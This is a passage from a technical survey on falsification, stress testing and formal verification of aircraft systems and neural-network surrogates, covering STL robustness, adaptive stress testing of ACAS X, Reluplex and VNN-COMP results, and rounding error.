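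$$\rho\big(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}(h \ge c)\big) = \min_{a \le t \le b}\,\big(h(t) - c\big), \qquad \rho\big(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}(h \ge c)\big) = \max_{a \le t \le b}\,\big(h(t) - c\big)$$

Joining two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of their values.

Suppose an aircraft flying through a downdraught must stay at or above 500 ft for the first 20 seconds, and must reach 600 ft at some moment between 20 and 25 seconds. Two simulated flights give these altitudes in feet:

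| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 900 | 720 | 590 | 530 | 560 | 480 |
| Flight B | 900 | 700 | 540 | 480 | 510 | 620 |

The lowest altitude of flight A in the first 20 seconds is 530 ft, so its robustness for the minimum altitude is +30. The 480 ft at the end doesn't count because it comes after the window. Flight B drops to 480 ft within the window, so its robustness is −20, and it is a counterexample even though it recovers. The results are reversed for the second requirement, where flight A scores 560 − 600 = −40 and flight B scores 620 − 600 = +20. The calculation uses only recorded altitudes, so it would miss a dip to 490 ft between two samples. A real simulation records the altitude much more often than every five seconds.

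Robustness is harder to interpret when a requirement mixes units. If an aircraft must stay at least 500 ft above the ground and within 30 degrees of bank, margins of 20 ft and 25 degrees combine to give a robustness of 20. The search then works on altitude only because 20 is the smaller number. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes ForeSee, a tool built to deal with this problem.

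Some tests use STL without the margin. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) checks a rule that if the battery is low in flight, a parachute must open within a set delay. The check returns only true or false, so a parachute that opens just in time gets the same result as one that opens at once, and a search can't use the result to identify which flight came closer to failing.

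### Driving the robustness below zero

Falsification is a search for a flight with negative robustness. It works like the searches described earlier for single inputs, with $-\rho$ as the fitness function and a whole simulated flight for each candidate.

An input signal has a value at every moment, so engineers first reduce it to a few control points and let the software fill in the values between them. In a benchmark used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven control points set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake, so the search covers ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is about +0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2, which violates the requirement.

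The fourth throttle point lies at 25 seconds, outside the window, but it affects the throttle from about 17 seconds onwards because the software interpolates between points. The spacing of control points also limits what a search can find. With one every eight seconds, no search could produce two bursts of throttle within five seconds, even if those bursts would break the requirement.

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, compares falsification tools on shared benchmarks. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used OpenAI's language model gpt-5-mini as the optimiser on the same benchmarks. They gave it the requirement, the names of the signals, and the results of recent flights, including the moment that determined the robustness. To save money, they stopped each attempt after 100 simulations. The table shows how many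 attempts succeeded and the average number of simulations in the successful ones.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 competition tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below speed limit | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Spacing in a line of five cars, fifth requirement | 10 of 10 (28.5) | 10 of 10 (31.4) | 10 of 10 (17.1) |
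| Steam condenser pressure | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

The F-16 result shows how much better guided search can be than random search. Up to 15,000 random simulations found no failure, while the best tool, FReaK, found one with a single simulation per attempt. That count probably excludes the random simulation FReaK normally runs first to build its model of the system.

The language model ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six of them its first simulation was a counterexample every time. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, but a language model can reason that more throttle means more speed. The model may also have seen these public benchmarks in training. It found no counterexamples for four requirements, but it had only a fifteenth of the usual budget and might find some with a larger one.

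### Requirements tables in Simulink

Engineers build many simulations in Simulink, a program for modelling systems as connected blocks, but few of these engineers write temporal logic. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (Formica, George and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements tables, a format that Simulink already supports. Each row gives a precondition, a postcondition that must hold whenever the precondition does, and optionally how long the precondition must hold before the postcondition applies. A row might require the rate of descent to be under 1,000 ft/min whenever the aircraft has been below 1,000 ft for five seconds.

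Their tool turns the table into a monitor that runs inside the simulation. While a row's precondition is true, the monitor calculates the margin on the postcondition. Otherwise, it sets that row's margin to infinity. A flight's score is the smallest margin of any row at any moment. The score therefore doesn't guide a search toward making a rare precondition true, and a flight that levelled off at 1,010 ft would score the same as one that stayed at 30,000 ft.

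The three test models were a car's automatic transmission, a cruise controller for an industrial driving simulator, and an example from the Simulink documentation. None was an aircraft. Formica and colleagues paired several versions of each model with several versions of its table to get 60 combinations, and ran the search ten times on each. They used simulated annealing, which changes the current test at random and sometimes accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck too early. They then repeated the experiment with random sampling.

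| Model | Combinations in which annealing found a failure | Average simulations, annealing | Average simulations, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 23 of 24 | 73.4 | 25.9 |
| Cruise controller | 21 of 24 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Documentation example | 7 of 12 | 24.1 | 39.0 |

Annealing found a failure in 51 of the 60 combinations (85%). In the five documentation examples where it found none, the model cannot violate the requirement.

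Random sampling did better on two of the three models because their failures were easy to find. The cruise controller, for example, tends to fail on slopes steeper than 2.5 degrees, which make up three eighths of the permitted range. When Formica and colleagues narrowed the input ranges for one transmission combination, random sampling succeeded in 5 of 10 runs and took 403 simulations on average, while annealing succeeded in all 10 and took 148. On a narrowed cruise-controller problem, the two methods differed by only one successful run, 8 against 7. Mature aircraft systems should resemble the harder cases, since their developers will have removed the easy failures.

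### Saving simulations with a surrogate

One simulation of the cruise controller took 47 seconds, and a detailed aircraft simulation can take far longer. A surrogate model can screen candidates first. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop:

1. Run the full simulation on some inputs and fit a surrogate to the results.
2. Search the surrogate for a violation.
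3. Run that input on the full simulation.
4. If the violation was false, add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and search again.

This loop corrects false alarms, but it is much less likely to correct the surrogate's wrong predictions that an input is safe, because those inputs may never be run in the full simulation.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used a surrogate that they did not refit to test PX4-Avoidance, software that steers a drone around obstacles. Each test places two boxes near the planned route and is critical if the drone passes within 1.5 m of either. The surrogate is a small neural network, which they trained on 2,716 simulations of one straight route to predict how close the drone comes to the boxes. To use it on other missions, they shifted and rotated one leg of each mission to match that route.

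Of the 900 tests then simulated on three missions, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with about 10% of the training tests, which came from a random generator with some built-in knowledge. The two rates come from different missions, so the comparison is approximate. Counting the training runs, it took 3,616 simulations to find those 375 tests, which is again about 10%. The surrogate therefore saves work only if engineers reuse it on more missions.

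The surrogate's typical error (RMSE) was 0.50 m on the original route. It rose to 0.71 m on a mission with one leg through the obstacle area, and to 1.35 and 1.46 m on missions with two and three such legs. The last two errors are almost as large as the 1.5 m limit, yet 34% and 42% of the selected tests on those missions were critical. A surrogate this inaccurate can still help find critical tests, but its predictions aren't enough to show that the rejected tests are safe.

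Shrinah and colleagues also compared their tests with entries to a drone-testing competition. Under the 2026 rules, their tests had the most varied obstacles on all three missions but ranked only third or fourth for how varied the resulting flight paths were. Counting different inputs can therefore overstate how many different behaviours a set of tests has tried.

### Searching for the most likely failure

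The worst failure a falsification tool finds may be one that would never happen in practice. For example, almost any collision avoidance system fails if the other aircraft dives at the aircraft it protects in the last second. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed the method further in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, while testing prototypes of ACAS X for the FAA.

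AST treats the test as a game against the system. At each time step $t$, the search picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a turn by the other pilot, and the simulation moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A statistical model gives the likelihood $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of each disturbance. The search collects a reward at each step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the flight ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the flight ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

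Here $d$ is the miss distance, or how close the flight came to failing, and $R_E$ is a constant that can be zero. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among flights that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. With $R_E = 0$ and distances in feet, three encounters might score as follows:

| Combined likelihood of the disturbances | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
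| 0.01 | Failure | −4.6 |
| 0.0001 | Failure | −9.2 |
| 0.5 | Miss by 800 ft | −800.7 |

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. The tree's branches are sequences of disturbances already tried. Each simulation follows the tree down to a new branch, finishes with random disturbances, and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. At each fork, the search takes the disturbance with the highest value of

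$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average reward after that disturbance, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the fork, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c = 100$ and $N = 100$. A disturbance tried 20 times with an average of −300 gets a value of −252. One tried only twice with an average of −400 gets −248, so the search tries the second one next, despite its worse average.

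The possible disturbances are endless, so a rule also limits how quickly new ones enter the tree. With the settings for ACAS X, a fork visited 100 times has about 25 disturbances. The FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there.

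### What the search found in ACAS X

A failure in this study was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. AST found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a collision rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the disturbances.

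Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to the first advisory. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. Testing one advisory at a time would probably miss this, because the advisory was reasonable when the system gave it.

In some three-aircraft encounters, the systems exchanged messages in pairs and each aircraft received conflicting instructions. The systems then instructed all three to follow the same vertical rate, and the aircraft closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

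Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and the older TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight paths in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. The ACAS X failures came from 10 of the starting positions and the TCAS failures from 22. In one of the TCAS failures, the system reversed its advice while the pilots were still responding to the earlier advice, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times.

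The most likely failure that the search finds is only as realistic as the model of disturbances. In these simulations, sensors had no noise and pilots always followed advisories after the delay, so the search couldn't find failures caused by a bad altitude reading or an ignored advisory. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first advisory. Lee and colleagues therefore think that sudden manoeuvres towards the other aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts.

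### Stress testing a flight management system

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since applied AST to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested a program that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. Each test used a 12-waypoint route from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with winds. The length of the curved path in each turn should equal its radius times the angle turned, and they counted a difference of more than 10 ft as a failure.

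| Method, 5,000 tests each | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 4,394 | Test 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Test 249 |
| Random waypoints | 5 | Test 128 |
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best tests found so far. Sampling routes from the navigation database is a proxy for the developers' usual practice of checking every route in it.

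Once AST finds a failure, it keeps making small changes to raise that failure's likelihood, so many of the 4,394 failures are nearly the same. Many had two identical waypoints in a row. In a more interesting case, two waypoints were about 486 ft apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its end.

The reward in this study also discouraged the search from finding small failures, so the search may have avoided some that it could have reported. When a test failed, Moss and colleagues multiplied $\log p - d$ by 100, where $d$ is negative for a failure and more negative for a larger one. This increases the reward only if $\log p - d$ is positive. If $\log p$ is −200, for example, an error of 12 ft scores about −18,200, while an error of 9 ft, which isn't a failure, scores about −210. An error of 3 nautical miles scores about +55,000.

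These tests were open-loop because the program received a whole route and returned a whole path. Moss and colleagues note that learning whether each failure matters in operation would require simulating it in the complete system, with guidance and aircraft dynamics. None of the sampled database routes failed, so the faults may affect few real flights unless pilots enter waypoints by hand.

### When a search finds nothing

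AST found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. This uncertainty is the main objection to all the methods in this section. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* also notes that stress testing gives no guarantee because it doesn't try every scenario.

The requirements-table experiments show that a search can find no failure even when one exists. On one version of the transmission, annealing found no failure in ten runs, but random sampling found one in every run. On one version of the cruise controller, annealing also found none, and Formica and colleagues concluded that a violation was probably impossible, although their own random sampling found one in 1 of 10 runs. An earlier tool had found no failures in three other versions of the controller. The new tool found failures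 in those versions, and tests on the physical driving simulator confirmed them.

Researchers who use these methods reply that the methods are meant to find faults, not to prove that there are none. Moss and colleagues propose AST as an addition to requirements-based testing during development. This defence is fair, but it means that an applicant can't present a search that finds no failures as proof of safety.

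Another reply is the mathematical result that the tree search Lee and colleagues used approaches the best possible answer as the number of simulations grows without limit. But this guarantees little about a search that stops after 2,000 simulations, and the theory gives no number at which it would be safe to stop.

Methods that can prove the absence of failures have limits too. They are hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often apply them to a simplified model or to one part of the system. A search can run the actual software with detailed models of pilots and aircraft. It makes sense to do both, because a search that finds no failures may have missed some, and a proof about a simplified model may not hold for the real program.

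Engineers can also measure how good a search is by planting known faults. If a search finds a planted fault in 8 of 10 runs, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is about $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Three runs that find nothing are therefore reasonable evidence against faults that are equally easy to find, but not against harder ones or events that the simulator cannot produce.

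## When can a requirement be proved for every input instead of tested?

Formal verification analyzes every input in a set at once, so it can prove that none of them violates a requirement. This is possible for neural networks because a trained network is a long formula built from multiplications, additions and one simple function that every unit applies.

### A proof for two units

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

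$$y = 2\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1)$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. An engineer could test a million inputs without finding a violation, but untested inputs would remain between them.

The quickest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each term from the ranges of its inputs. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, the first maximum lies between 0 and 1, and doubling it gives at most 2. The second maximum is at least 0, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the method treats the two terms as if they had separate inputs. For $y$ to reach 2, the first term would need $x_1 = 1$ and the second would need $x_1 = 0$.

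Splitting on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ settles it:

- If $x_1 \le x_2$, the first unit gives zero, so $y = -x_1$, which is at most 0.
- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $y = 2(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 = x_1 - 2x_2$, which is at most 1.

So $y$ is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs, and the requirement holds. The second unit needed no split because $x_1$ is never negative.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, the curve $\max(0, z)$ lies on or below the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Replacing the first unit with this line gives

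$$y \;\le\; 2\cdot\frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} - x_1 \;=\; 1 - x_2 \;\le\; 1$$

The two $x_1$ terms cancel because the line, unlike an interval, is written in terms of the inputs. This method is called linear bound propagation. In a deep network, each replaced unit loosens the bound, and the final bound may again be too loose to prove the requirement. Tools then split the problem into parts and compute new bounds for each, a procedure called branch and bound.

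They can also split the input space into boxes. If $x_1$ is at most 0.5, interval bounds give $y \le 1$. If $x_1$ is at least 0.5, the bounds give $y \le 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, which is just enough. This works well with few inputs, but each additional input multiplies the number of boxes.

Solvers look for an input that violates the requirement, which here means one with $y > 1.5$. They write the network as equations and inequalities, with two cases for each unit that can switch between zero and a positive value. Here both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such input exists. If the requirement were $y \le 0.9$, the solver would return the counterexample $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $y = 1$.

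A complete method gives a definite answer if it has enough time. An incomplete method, such as bound propagation without splitting, may answer "unknown".

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved requirements for 45 prototype networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 hidden units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20. The 45 networks together took up less than 3 MB and were meant to replace a table of over 2 GB.

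Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

With 300 units, a solver that tried every combination of cases would have to check $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, postpones splitting units into cases. It gives each unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and allows the two to be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting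 about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the cases for all the others.

| Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
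| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Three more requirements on consistent advice | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

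The refutation in the table's second-to-last row exposed a fault in a single network, which disagreed with the original table on the counterexample input. Simulations had already hinted at this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row exposed a fault in the requirement and led to no changes in the networks. Those networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable.

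### What current tools can prove

Researchers now compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The set includes the five problems that had timed out in 2017. On the first 45 problems, one of these tools, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each proof. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since most entrants used graphics processors.

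The table below shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on networks of different sizes. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Input values | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace, remaining useful life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
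| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner had no trouble with the largest network, but more than a third of the problems for a network with 2,000 times fewer parameters went unsolved. One reason is that the designers of the transformer set had removed the easy problems. Another is the size of the input set. Some VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, so most units stay either at zero or above it, and few need to be split into cases. Katz and colleagues had seen the same effect within one ACAS Xu network. Around one test point, they proved in 6 seconds that the advice stayed the same if every input moved by up to 0.01 on the network's scale. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took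 four hours.

Aircraft surrogates tend to be small, which should make proofs about them easier. The anti-icing network has only 448 units, so proofs about it should be feasible even over wide ranges of its eight inputs.

The tools contain bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, on a set of problems built to expose such errors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its two developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Someone should check those 200 results before relying on them.

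A better safeguard would be for each tool to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

### Proving a sensitivity rule

The small network also shows how to prove a rule about which way the output moves when an input rises. When $x_1 \le x_2$, $y$ equals $-x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. Otherwise, $y$ equals $x_1 - 2x_2$, which falls as $x_2$ rises. Together, the cases prove that raising $x_2$ never raises $y$. The rule that raising $x_1$ never lowers $y$ is false, because with $x_2 = 0.5$, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers $y$ from 0 to −0.5.

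For a larger network, engineers can give a solver two identical copies. To check the rule that hotter supply air warms the wing skin, they would set a higher supply temperature in the second copy and keep the other inputs equal. The solver would then search for a pair of inputs where the second copy predicts a skin more than 2 °C colder. If it proves that no such pair exists, the rule holds to within that tolerance for every pair in the set, including those a particle swarm search would never reach. This takes more computation because the problem has twice as many units, or 896 for the anti-icing network.

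Until May 2026, the standard file format for such problems could not describe several copies of a network, or linear relations between inputs. The version released that month allows both, and the 2026 competition used it for 50 monotonicity requirements on ACAS Xu networks. Four tools refuted all 50. Ladner and colleagues give no physical reason to expect these requirements to hold, so the refutations may reflect poorly chosen requirements as much as faults in the networks.

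### Proofs about the flight loop

The 2017 proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of aircraft states through time. Suppose an aircraft is flying level, between 200 and 230 ft below a level intruder, ten seconds before their closest approach. If bounds on the network show that it can only advise "stay level" or "descend" anywhere in this set, and the aircraft descends at 25 ft per second, the gap after one second is between 200 and 255 ft. The analysis then bounds the network's advice for the new set, and repeats this every second. If the advice never includes a climb, the gap after ten seconds is between 200 and 480 ft, and the aircraft have stayed more than 100 ft apart throughout.

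If the bounds can't rule out "climb", the smallest possible gap shrinks by 25 ft per second and falls to 75 ft after five seconds. The proof then fails. This can happen even if the network would never give that advice, because each step adds some states that the aircraft can't reach. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps but takes more computation.

Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have proved collision avoidance in the loop for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They also cite a later comparison of methods for such systems that found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

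An invariant can replace the step-by-step calculation. Engineers define a set of states that contains no unsafe ones, then prove that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. An aircraft that starts in the set then stays safe for as long as it flies, because the same argument applies at every step. The 2026 competition included twelve problems of this type with two to six state variables, and the best tools proved six and refuted six.

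These proofs depend on the model of everything around the network. In another set of problems, which concerns the stability of a small quadrotor, a neural network approximates the aircraft's motion. Two tools solved all 80, but their proofs don't cover any difference between the approximation and a real quadrotor. Similarly, in a set about an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, an image generator replaces the camera, and two numbers represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools proved 59 of 60 requirements for all images the generator can produce within the stated limits, but a real camera may produce other images.

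### Braking distance at Airbus

An aircraft that needs more runway than the crew expect may run off the end. Airbus has a physics-based model of braking distance that is too computationally demanding to run on board, so its researchers trained small neural networks to replace it. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes how they tried to ensure that the networks never predict a shorter distance than the physics-based model.

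An ordinary network trained for accuracy predicted too short a distance in about 55% of test cases, as expected if errors fall on both sides. The simplest remedy is to add a fixed distance to every prediction. Choosing that distance from separate data, and adapting the training to it, gave very high confidence that under-estimates occur in at most 4 of 10,000 cases. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94, so a typical error grew from about 2 to 10. But a statistical guarantee holds only for landings drawn from the same distribution as the data, and it still allows some under-estimates.

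To rule them out, the team needed a proof that involves both the network and the reference model, which they could run but not write as a simple formula. They used the fact that braking distance grows with speed. Let $\hat{f}$ be the network, $f$ the reference model, and $B$ a small box of inputs. Then for every $x$ in the box,

$$\hat{f}(x) \;\ge\; \min_{B}\hat{f} \;\ge\; f(x_{\text{worst}}) \;\ge\; f(x)$$

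where $x_{\text{worst}}$ is the corner with the longest distance. A verification tool proves the middle inequality. The last one follows from the physics, and would fail if the reference model ever predicted a shorter distance at a higher speed.

The smaller the box, the more accurate the network can be and still pass the proof. Suppose the reference model gives 1,000 m at 125 knots, and distance grows with the square of speed. For a box from 120 to 125 knots, the network must predict at least 1,000 m everywhere, which is about 78 m more than the true distance of 922 m at 120 knots. If the box starts at 124 knots, the excess at its lower edge need only be about 16 m.

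In one experiment, Ducoffe's team used worst-case points to train a network whose output could only increase as its inputs increased. The network came with a guarantee, but its RMSE was 445.7, against 3.3 for an ordinary network. Ducoffe gives no units, but an error this much larger could easily make the surrogate useless, because it would warn of overruns on runways that are long enough. A later approach put no restriction on the network's shape and computed proven upper and lower limits on its error, splitting the input range into smaller regions wherever the limits were too loose. The network examined this way was highly conservative. Engineers could use such limits to see how much of the safety margin they can remove.

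The team also wanted the network's predictions to move in the right direction as its inputs changed, because an over-estimate can still fall when it should rise. Some inputs were discrete, and gradient-based checks don't work for those. Gurobi, an exact solver, completed the analysis in under ten hours on a laptop.

### Remaining useful life at Collins Aerospace

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) examined whether proofs of this kind could support certification, with a focus on robustness. Its case study is a network that estimates a mechanical component's remaining life from sensor readings taken over time. Maintenance crews could use these estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule.

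Collins also gave the verification competition three such networks with three kinds of requirement. The robustness requirements let 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% around a measured point and limit how much the estimate may change. The monotonicity requirements state that when readings shift by 5% to 20%, the estimate must move in the expected direction. The third kind states that if the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

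In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 refutations, so current tools can handle an industrial network of this size. But the robustness and monotonicity proofs apply only near the chosen points. With 400 or more inputs, nobody could combine enough of these neighbourhoods to cover all the conditions the component might meet.

EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded in 2023 that the tools still needed to scale to larger networks with more inputs. Their findings went into MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of the project's three test cases.

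### Someone has to write the requirement

A tool can prove a requirement only if someone has written it down precisely. Airbus could require the surrogate's output to stay above the reference model's because the reference model exists. For anti-icing, engineers have no formula for the true skin temperature, so they can prove that the network satisfies the sensitivity rules but not that its predictions are accurate.

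Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes two NASA tools from around 2021 that help with such proofs. FRET translates requirements from restricted English into temporal logic and can check whether any system could satisfy all of them at once, whatever its surroundings do. It did not yet handle probabilities, which many requirements for learned components need. Prophecy starts from the network and proposes statements of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output has this property", then tries to prove them. An engineer still has to decide whether the behavior described in each statement is what the network should do.

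### Impossible inputs in the box

Verification tools usually take a separate range for each input, so they also check combinations outside the flight envelope. A proof that covers every combination still holds for those that can occur in flight, but a counterexample may be a combination that can't occur.

In the small network, suppose $x_2$ can't physically be less than half of $x_1$. A requirement that $y$ stay below 0.5 fails on the box because $y = 1$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. That input is impossible, and $y$ is never above 0 for the possible inputs. A solver can include this constraint directly because it is linear. For curved limits, engineers can use many small boxes or approximate the curve with straight lines, as long as the resulting region still contains every input that can occur in flight.

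### The cost of covering everything

Using smaller boxes quickly increases the computing time. In one ACAS Xu study, researchers fixed both speeds and the time to conflict, which left three inputs, and divided their ranges into 304,000 boxes. Ducoffe reports that, for a network from the Reluplex work, a fast incomplete method settled 74% of the boxes in 15 minutes, while a complete method took 198 hours. Dividing all five inputs just as finely would take more than a billion boxes.

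How a network is trained changes these times considerably. For another network, trained on deliberately difficult inputs, the complete method took 4 hours and 20 minutes. However, networks trained to make robustness provable can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per problem, ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems. For one of the wider networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

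*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand units. The competition results show that this is far too low for yes-or-no questions about limited input sets. It is more realistic for the harder question of what share of the inputs breaks a requirement. The paper reports that exact counting took hours on ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

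### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order. A network does thousands of such additions, and a different processor or software library may do them in another order.

Rounding error rarely matters if the proof leaves a margin. The small network's output never exceeds 1, so a rounding error of 0.0001 can't push it past the limit of 1.5. If the limit were exactly 1, the same error could violate the requirement despite the proof. Engineers can guard against this by calculating the largest possible rounding error and proving a limit that is stricter by that amount. A collision avoidance network needs another check, because it issues the advisory with the lowest score. Where two scores are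 almost equal, a tiny error can change the advisory from "weak left" to "weak right".

The tools that produce the proofs also round numbers. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated error and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for the graphics processors it uses for larger networks.

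The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so one tool could prove a requirement while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the permitted input set, and both could count as correct. Inputs must now satisfy their limits exactly. A counterexample whose output falls short of violating the requirement by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer overturns another tool's proof.

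The organisers specified one version of the software that runs the networks, so that everyone gets the same answer in borderline cases. An aircraft computer may run different software on a different processor, so its manufacturer would also have to show that the network behaves on that computer as it did in the proof.

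## How far can the simulation itself be trusted?

Even if a proof shows that Airbus's braking network never predicts a shorter stopping distance than its reference model, an aircraft could still run off the end of a wet runway if the reference model underestimates the distance needed. Any test or proof that compares a learned model with a simulation has this limitation, because the simulation has errors of its own.

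Let $y$ be the real value, $f$ the simulation's prediction and $\hat{f}$ the surrogate's prediction. Then

$$\hat{f} - y = (\hat{f} - f) + (f - y)$$

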